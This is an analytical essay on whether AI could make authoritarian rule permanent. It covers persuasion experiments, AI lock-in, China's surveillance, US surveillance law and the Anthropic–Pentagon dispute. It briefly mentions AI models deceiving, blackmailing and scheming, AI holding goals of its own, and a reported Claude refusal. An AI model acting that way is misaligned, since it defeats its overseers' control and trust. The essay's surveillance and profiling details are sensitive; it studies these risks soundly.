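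Surveillance could make the security forces more reliable much sooner. If a state watched only its 2 million police and soldiers instead of a billion people, it could spend 500 times as much on watching each one for the same total. An officer who doubts his orders has to find out whether his colleagues share those doubts, and he can't safely ask if AI reads his messages and records his conversations. Human soldiers may then keep obeying even if most of them would prefer to stop.

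That wouldn't help if soldiers refused on the spot, as some do when facing a crowd that includes their neighbours. They don't need to plan this, so their earlier messages may give no sign of it.

A ruler with autonomous weapons would no longer need soldiers to agree, but would still need people to maintain and update the machines. Amodei mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Relying on so few people also makes the ruler vulnerable. A single engineer, or a foreign intelligence service with the engineer's password, might be able to turn off the whole force, which no colonel has ever been able to do. A ruler could make this harder by dividing control among several people, but then any of them could refuse to cooperate.

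### Changing people's minds

Personalised propaganda could make much surveillance unnecessary, because people who like their government don't need to be watched. Amodei expects that AI agents will be able to talk many people, perhaps most, into any ideology after getting to know them over months or years. As evidence, he cites the strong effects that weaker models already have on some users, such as falling in love with a chatbot or developing delusions while talking to one. These cases show that AI can influence some people a lot, but not that anyone can choose what it makes them believe.

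Experiments give a better idea of how well current models can persuade ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering nearly 19,000 conversations with about 6,900 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either AI or a human, without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

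| Persuader | Increase in agreement over the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement afterwards was too small to rule out chance.

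The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. It answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. This helps propagandists, who can produce false claims as easily as true ones.

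In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to AI gave 21 pence more and people who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Most of these effects didn't last. In September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same positions again. Among them, the effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its effect on giving was also too small to detect.

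Other experiments found a similar decline. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made American Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of that warmth had faded a week later.

A government could repeat the conversations. Suppose it arranges one a month, each adds 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. The total then rises towards about 22 points (13 + 5.2 + 2.1 and so on) and stays there as long as the conversations continue. The actual total could be higher, because the decline seems to slow after the first month, or lower, because later conversations may add much less than the first. Hackenburg and his co-authors list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

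Even a lasting change of opinion might not make people obey. A ruler mostly cares about behaviour, such as whether people inform on a neighbour or stay at home during a protest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations increased the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

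The participants were also paid volunteers who had little at stake. Agreeing with a policy position after a pleasant chat is very different from supporting the police who arrested your brother. In ordinary life, people can end the chat, talk to friends or hear opposing views. A dictatorship could change some of this by blocking other sources of information and building its propaganda into the AI that people use for work and company. The experiments might therefore underestimate what a determined state could do over ten years, but they give no direct evidence for the kind of brainwashing Amodei describes.

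But propaganda can be useful without convincing everyone. In the example of the ten protesters, persuading only the second person to stay home would leave the first protesting alone.

### Whether control could last

To last for centuries, a regime needs a very low yearly risk of falling. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for 1,000 years. To have an even chance of surviving that long, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%.

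No totalitarian government has come close to lasting indefinitely. Caplan notes that Hitler's rule lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat (Econlib, 2005, extracts from a book chapter published in 2008). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives war, resistance and failed succession as the usual reasons such states fell.

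Caplan asks whether this was bound to happen or just luck. He thinks a totalitarian state's survival depends mainly on finding successors who want to continue it, and that foreign countries make this difficult. To keep up with freer rivals, the state has to let its future leaders learn about them, and those leaders may then lose faith in their own system. He therefore sees the main dangers as any technology that helps solve the succession problem and movement towards a world government, which would leave no rivals.

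He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously. The estimate also long predates today's AI, which might be the kind of technology he was worried about.

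In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that powerful AI would make it technically possible to set up an institution that pursues the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. Their main reason is that a computer can copy digital information exactly and correct any errors. People forget, change their minds and die, but an AI system's goals could stay the same from one copy to the next. Their claim depends on the institution being strong enough to defend itself, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to create it. They didn't claim that anyone would set up such an institution.

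Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how such control could last. The founders write a constitution, train an AI system to understand and enforce it, and give the system the power to do so. They store copies of the system in several places. Some AI systems will have to learn new things, which could change them, so the original is reloaded from time to time to check that they still follow the constitution.

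Having several copies helps a lot if they fail independently. Suppose there are ten, each has a 10% chance of being destroyed in any decade, and the survivors always replace the lost ones. The chance of losing all ten in the same decade is one in 10 billion. But every copy would share any flaw in the software, and a world war could destroy them all at once.

AI could help a dictatorship most during succession. A new leader could not change course as Deng did if AI controlled the police and the army and enforced the old leader's rules. But the old leader would have to give up control too, since AI that takes orders from him might later take orders from somebody else. Many dictators would hate to be bound by rules they could no longer change. Like coup plotters, they would also have to trust AI that might have goals of its own. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours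 researchers have seen in AI models.

The forum post *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* objects that ruling families change. Over thousands of generations their inherited values would drift, and bad marriages and chance usually ruin a dynasty much sooner. The author makes an exception for AI rulers that don't evolve or learn. Finnveden and his co-authors have something very close to that in mind, so the objection doesn't work against their argument.

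Learning is a more serious difficulty. An AI that never learned would struggle with weapons, diseases or ideas that its founders hadn't imagined. If it does learn, the original copy has to judge whether its successor's response to something completely unfamiliar is still faithful to the constitution. Exact copying can preserve the text and the original system, but it can't show what the founders would have wanted in a situation they never thought about. The government could therefore stay stable for a very long time and still do things its founders would have hated.

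AI would make popular revolts less likely, mainly by stopping people from organising. It would do less to prevent revolts at the top until it could replace the engineers and commanders the ruler depends on. Before then, a strike or mutiny could still bring down the regime.

Foreign rivals are the hardest of the three to eliminate. They have ended totalitarian rule by winning wars and, more slowly, by being visibly richer and freer. AI could weaken the second kind of pressure. If it does the research and runs the factories, a closed country no longer needs curious, well-informed people to keep up, and its leaders no longer need to let their successors see the world. War would remain a danger to the regime as long as other countries had comparable weapons.

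Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would protect those countries from conquest, because powerful AI might find hidden nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He also worries that a country with a lead in AI could keep extending it. But he doesn't think a balance of power would solve the problem. The world could split into blocs that are too strong to conquer each other, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and each could repress its own people indefinitely.

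This is possible, but each bloc would have to avoid losing a war for centuries, and all of them would have to stay repressive. If even one were free, people elsewhere might hear about it, and dissidents would have somewhere to go. A single world government would leave no other country to hear about or flee to. Caplan warned that people might create one out of fear of some other catastrophe, and that it could turn out to be more dangerous than the catastrophe they feared.

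## How far has China gone towards AI-based control?

China is the best place to test these ideas, because its police have been buying AI for more than a decade and researchers have measured some of the results. The Chinese Communist Party has never allowed a competitive national election, so its rule was authoritarian long before it had AI. It is less clear how much AI has added to the party's control, and whether AI has begun to replace the people the party depends on.

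### Cameras, databases and censorship

Much of the system goes back to the Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how it works. Local police keep a database of residents and a separate list of people who might threaten stability. Hotels, internet cafés, railway stations and airports scan identity cards and pass the data on. The list can include someone who keeps petitioning the government about a grievance. If that person books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

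The ministry began adding street cameras in the late 2000s and later added facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

China has used AI-based control most harshly in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and having WhatsApp on a phone. According to a leaked bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people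 in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

Such crude criteria must have flagged many harmless people, but the authorities used the platform anyway. Officials also collected much of the data by going door to door with the app.

Online censorship relies partly on the police and partly on Chinese internet companies, which are liable for what their users post. The Golden Shield includes software that searches forums for keywords and reports signs of unrest, along with tools for attacking websites and posting fabricated comments. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have also had to make its answers conform to "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no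 more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second limit stops companies from meeting the first by making their models refuse to discuss China at all.

China's rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, took effect in July 2026. The draft from December 2025 banned content that endangers national security and required companies to look for signs of emotional dependence and step in. The second requirement could protect lonely users, but it also makes companies monitor what people confide to a chatbot.

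*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), examines newer systems, including AI in censorship, policing and the courts. According to a news report reproduced on Longterm Wiki, it describes tools for predicting demonstrations and monitoring the moods of prison inmates. Officials' use of these tools doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, also supported the research, according to its announcement *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025).

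AI companies occasionally catch Chinese officials using their products. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had tried to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, as part of "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

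Other users have asked for help with surveillance itself. One, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a tool that would analyse the police records and travel histories of Uyghurs and other minorities, according to BreezyScroll's account of an OpenAI report. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts of likely Chinese origin that asked for help designing systems to monitor social media. These requests don't show that anyone built a working system. OpenAI can also only see people who use its own models, and Chinese officials can use Chinese ones instead.

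### Social credit is not a single score

China has no national score that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour, though many people outside the country believe it does. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, described work on a nationwide system that would assess everyone's conduct, but "social credit" is a loose name for separate arrangements, including the central bank's loan records, company inspection records, and blacklists kept by courts and regulators. The best-known blacklist is for people who ignore a court order to pay a debt, and it stops them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets.

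Some towns have given residents points for good conduct, but these local schemes mostly offered small rewards. Sesame Credit, which foreigners often mistake for the government's score, is a commercial product of Ant Group, a payment company. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, told Rachel Cheung in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024) that social credit is technically much harder to build than the neighbourhood patrols the party also uses. But the police can stop the petitioner on the train without giving him a score.

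### Does facial recognition prevent unrest?

Beraja and his co-authors tested whether AI helps the Chinese government suppress unrest, and whether the government's purchases help AI companies in return. They collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats that the news media reported between 2014 and 2020, of almost 3 million government contracts, and of software from 7,837 facial recognition companies. Police and other security agencies had signed about 28,000 of the contracts with these companies.

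They first compared each of 344 prefectures, areas that usually consist of a city and its surrounding counties, with itself over time. When a prefecture had more unrest, its police bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. An increase of about 18 unrest events (one standard deviation) was followed by an increase of roughly 0.7 contracts (0.2 standard deviations).

Something else, such as a change in the local economy, could have caused both the protests and the software orders, so the researchers used the weather to estimate the effect. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may affect whether a particular city has protests, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to order software. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the result depends partly on how a computer randomly divides the data, and the median across 100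 divisions was 0.24, much closer to the simple estimate.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much unrest increased when the weather favoured it. The increase was about a quarter smaller for each standard deviation of past facial recognition purchases. Where police had also bought street cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

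This is the strongest evidence that AI has helped an authoritarian government prevent unrest, but the estimate's margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The data also include only events that reached the news. If police with better technology kept more protests out of the news, AI would look more effective than it was. Beraja and colleagues doubt this, because they found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

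The companies that won police contracts also gained. In the two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Police contracts bring in money and large amounts of data, and a company can use both to develop other products. These companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contract came from another public body, though exporting remained rare.

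A count of new products doesn't show how good they are, and the researchers accept that most were small improvements. Still, repression created demand for new technology in this industry, which weakens the hope that dictatorships will fall behind because inventors fear the state will take what they build.

### More arrests and slower welfare growth

Xu studied how a government's treatment of its people changes when it can identify its opponents more accurately. A government that can't tell determined opponents from people who are merely unhappy has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with pensions and clinics. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them and spending less on everyone else may be cheaper.

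Xu tested this on about 2,860 counties, which the Golden Shield reached at different times. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, ahead of some 280 others. He compared how spending changed in the two groups (difference-in-differences) and found that security spending rose 11.6% more in counties with early surveillance. A second method, which allows for the possibility that counties already spending more on repression adopted surveillance sooner, gave 3.6%. Xu treats these figures as upper and lower bounds.

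He then looked at several parts of the county budget together:

| Spending | Average change after surveillance, compared with other counties |
|---|---|
| Public security | 28.8 million yuan more |
| Welfare | 30.7 million yuan less |
| Agriculture | 9.9 million yuan less |
| Education | no clear difference |

Welfare spending still grew in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly. The shortfall was larger than the extra spending on security, so local governments weren't simply moving money from one to the other.

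The second phase brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties in three waves, completed between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared the number of political prisoners in these counties with the number in other counties from 2006 to 2017, using 4,531 detentions recorded by human rights groups. The cameras added about 0.1 prisoners per county per year. The average was 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. The result held when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

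The evidence on public services in this phase is weaker. The number of hospital beds fell 2.4% behind, but welfare centres and school enrolment showed no clear change. Xu also counts smaller harvests as a sign of reduced support for farmers. This is questionable because counties that install urban cameras may also be building on farmland.

The first-phase comparison may also be biased, because Xu identified the early prefectures from a ministry list of prefectures commended for excellent work, and their police may have been unusually capable or well funded. His spending data end in 2007, long before modern AI. By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he couldn't test either explanation.

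### The people behind the cameras

In his book *The Sentinel State*, Minxin Pei argues that the party relies more on labour and organisation than on technology. He bases this on local government yearbooks, which sometimes reveal details that the central government keeps secret. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people act as general informants, mostly without pay. The police run separate informants.

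China's professional security forces are comparatively small. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts the uniformed police at about 2 million and the main domestic security agency at perhaps 100,000. To match East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, China would need a secret police of 8.4 million. The party can manage with fewer because it has cells in factories, villages and universities and controls many of the jobs and opportunities that people want.

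Only about 3% of the information from general informants is about people the party regards as enemies, such as dissidents or followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Officials use the rest to learn what is going on in society and where trouble might start. Local governments also divide towns into grids of about 1,000 people, each with a paid attendant who patrols and reports problems through a phone app.

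Pei estimates that the two main watch lists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Before politically sensitive dates, officials may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching 10 million people that way would take 50 million watchers, so officials can watch only a few people this closely. Cameras and phone tracking can't fully replace these watchers, since a hat or mask can defeat facial recognition and people can leave their phones at home. Informants are much harder to evade, because people have trouble working out which colleague or taxi driver is one.

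AI replaces some of this labour. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. But the counties Xu studied spent more on security after they got surveillance, and Pei says the equipment is expensive to maintain. So far, AI seems to have made the party's organisation better at watching people, but not to have replaced it.

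Technology can also make the human part more reliable. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) presents the work of Han Zhang, who notes that governments used to have little idea whether local police and grid workers were really patrolling. Digital tools now let their superiors monitor them.

On the other hand, people may get used to surveillance. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they reconsider the risk of breaking them. The paper was still under review in 2025.

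In November 2022, protests against COVID lockdowns surprised the Chinese government, which abandoned most of its COVID restrictions within weeks. Pei points out that the protests broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. He considers the first 24 hours crucial for preventing copycat protests. The surveillance system is designed to watch known threats, so it has trouble foreseeing protests by people who have never caused trouble. AI might recognise such people sooner, but it can't make frightened local officials act without orders.

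Local officials can also cause a scandal by misusing data. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the COVID health codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials. The depositors still protested the next month, and the state resorted to force and money despite having data on everyone's movements. Men in plain clothes beat the protesters, and the authorities then began repaying the smaller deposits.

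Pei says combining information from different places is difficult and data networks are prone to glitches. He also admits outsiders know little about how the high-tech surveillance works, since most accounts rely on records of what the police bought. His evidence mostly predates cheap AI that can read and summarise text. Such AI could sort millions of informants' reports, but people would still have to visit suspects at home or join underground churches.

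This reliance on people also limits what other governments can copy. They can buy Chinese cameras and watch their streets more closely, but, as Pei says, they can't import the Communist Party. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a summary of ASPI's research that calls China the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals among the companies they studied.

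### Who would hold the power?

If AI replaced the police and informants, power in China would probably go to party leaders and security chiefs, with company founders as rich subordinates. The party has already shown how easily it can discipline a founder. In October 2020, Jack Ma, who founded the technology company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later, the authorities stopped Ant Group, which he controlled, from selling over $34 billion of shares. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Beraja and colleagues write that he was detained, though the government never announced this. The authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in 2021, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

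The state can also influence companies more quietly. State-backed investors have taken stakes of about 1%, known as "golden shares", in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba. These stakes can give the investors a board seat or a say in important decisions. But the party also needs these companies to compete with foreign ones. In February 2025 its leader, Xi Jinping, met a group of entrepreneurs that included Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

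Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government that needs AI for political control has a reason to respect the property of the people who develop it. That would protect founders only as long as the party needed them. If AI could run AI companies and do their research, the party could replace a founder without losing much.

AI could also concentrate power within the party. Party committees at every level currently coordinate the police forces, universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies involved in surveillance. Pei thinks that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi's rule, and that Xi has stayed in power so long that he has to promote younger officials he barely knows. A leader in that position would have good reason to want AI that could monitor these officials and eventually do their jobs.

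### Would the party still provide for people?

The party says it wants to protect workers and reduce inequality. In 2021 Xi made "common prosperity" a priority, and Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan towards it. In an August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy, the government also told officials to assess the risks to employment and to favour uses of AI that create jobs. But in his 2021 speech on common prosperity, Xi warned against "welfarism" that rewards laziness. If AI could do most of the work, a party that relies mainly on jobs to support people would have to change its approach.

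How the government treats people who have already stopped working may be a better guide than its stated aims. Most elderly villagers depend on a basic pension, for which the national minimum in 2025 was 143 yuan a month, about $20. Retired civil servants receive many times as much. The government began introducing pensions for villagers in 2009 although no election forced it to, so it does provide something for people with little power. But it is much more generous to people whose loyalty it needs, as selectorate theory predicts.

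The party also has to worry about unrest. Pei says surveillance has worked well partly because a growing economy kept most people satisfied. He thinks the system could become overwhelmed if hardship drove another 1% of the population to protest or otherwise oppose the authorities. Local governments pay about 85% of the cost of domestic security, and many are already short of money. So if AI took people's jobs before it could replace police and informants, the party would have a strong reason to support the unemployed.

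That reason would weaken as AI took over more of the policing. Xu's results suggest that when surveillance improves, local governments already spend less on welfare than they otherwise would, although his data on this are old. Pei expects the party to use harsher methods if surveillance stops working. For now, that would mean relying on soldiers who might refuse. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army sent them in under other commanders.

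## Could the United States reach a similar outcome?

The United States has no ruling party with a cell in every factory and university, and American voters can still remove a government. But federal agencies can buy much of the information that Chinese police collect for themselves, and a few private companies own the AI that could analyze it. Authoritarian control could therefore start with purchases that look routine, so legal limits on what the government can buy and do matter a great deal.

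### What the law forbids and what it leaves open

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution bans unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant. For decades, courts held that the amendment didn't protect records people had given a company, such as a bank. The Supreme Court has been narrowing that exception. In 2018 it ruled that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it applied the same rule to a few hours of records held by Google, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

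The case began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. Police obtained a "geofence warrant", which required Google to hand over data on phones near the scene, including bystanders' phones. The Court left lower courts to decide whether a warrant this broad is valid, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

The ruling may not cover data that the government buys. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes a passage saying that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" the information, but an agency that buys the same records from a data broker doesn't demand them. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that the 2018 ruling didn't require it to get a warrant for location data it had bought, and that it had approved searches of Americans' data five times in two and a half years. A 1986 law stops phone and internet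 companies from simply giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover brokers who get their data from apps.

Foreign-intelligence law has another gap. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The resulting database includes messages Americans sent to those foreigners, and officials can search it for a particular American's messages. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, more than two dozen advocacy groups say agencies have abused this power to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

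The FBI says more than 99% of its searches now follow the rules. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical article in Homeland Security News Wire, cites press reports that a secret court ruling found agencies had used filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If that is right, the 99% figure leaves out unlogged searches. AI could make the problem much larger, because a model could read the whole database without any official typing in a name.

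Surveillance under Section 702 has so far continued, even though Congress let the law expire in June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 to renew it, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. Existing court orders let agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has testified that the lapse caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

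The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the armed forces from enforcing the law inside the country unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. One exception is the Insurrection Act, which gives the president wide discretion to use troops against unrest. Courts enforce limits on the use of troops. In December 2025, for example, the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued. But the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't cover civilian agencies, so it would not stop immigration agents or federal police from using drones and robots of their own, although the Fourth Amendment would still limit the force they used.

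### How AI turns records into a profile

Suppose a broker sells a year of location records for a phone, without its owner's name. The phone spends most nights at one house and most weekdays at one school. Only one person, a teacher, appears in both the property records for the house and the school's staff list, so the phone is almost certainly hers. The records also place it at a cancer clinic every three weeks, at a mosque on Fridays and at two demonstrations against deportations. An AI system could report that she is a Muslim who opposes the government's immigration policy, is being treated for cancer and probably depends on her employer for health insurance, all of which an official could use to intimidate her.

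Each record is fairly harmless by itself, and a detective could have put the records together by hand. As with messages, AI makes it cheap to do this for everyone. If a phone produces 200 location records a day and each takes 20 tokens, a model could read a year of them for less than $2 at GPT-5's launch price. Doing this for all 260 million American adults would cost about $475 million.

Amodei cited this practice as a reason to restrict military use of his company's model. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that mass surveillance of this kind is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The profile could also be wrong. The teacher may have lent her phone to her sister, and the teacher can't correct a file she doesn't know about.

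### What agencies already do with AI

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, uses AI more visibly than most federal agencies. In April 2025 it gave the data analysis company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build a system called ImmigrationOS. ICE's contract documents describe three tasks: choosing whom to arrest first, tracking who leaves the country, and managing each case through to deportation. ICE also uses Palantir's software to sort tips from the public, according to the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems.

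In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map. Each person has a file and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the health department. Palantir says that its customers control their own data and that it isn't building a master database of Americans.

ICE agents also use a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify. According to a Homeland Security document that 404 Media published, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of citizens. In one case the app gave two different names for the same woman.

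ICE has also asked other agencies for data they collected for different purposes. In 2025 it asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. That November, when ICE already had the addresses, a federal judge ruled that the IRS had broken the law by sharing them.

Local police add to what federal agents can find. Many use Flock cameras, which record passing cars and let departments search each other's data. In May 2025 a Texas officer searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Some cities have since ended their contracts with Flock.

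These records show that the government uses AI to find and identify people, mostly immigrants, but not that it uses AI to suppress the opposition. The closest documented step doesn't require AI. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas to identify the people behind accounts that criticised or tracked ICE. An agency that wants those names and already has profiling tools could quickly combine the two, but this is an inference.

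### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. The Defense Department accepted terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. It couldn't see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model it had delivered, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

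In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, though Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The word "lawful" mattered for surveillance because of the gaps in the law. If the government can legally buy every American's location history, a company that agrees to all lawful uses has agreed to help analyse it.

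The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it objected to a supplier having any say. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight, and that a supplier who can withhold technology is a risk even if it means no harm. This concern is reasonable, because nobody elected Amodei and a company that could veto military decisions would also be a case of elite capture.

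But the government did more than choose another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting it off within days. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

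Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair process. The law in that case covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. Lin added that the department was free to buy its AI from another company.

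On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law, passed in 2018, doesn't require hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse during a battle, because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and the government said Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The dissenting judge thought this law required hostile intent too.

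Lin's order makes both incidents look less serious. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic soon fixed the problem. In what appears to be the other incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

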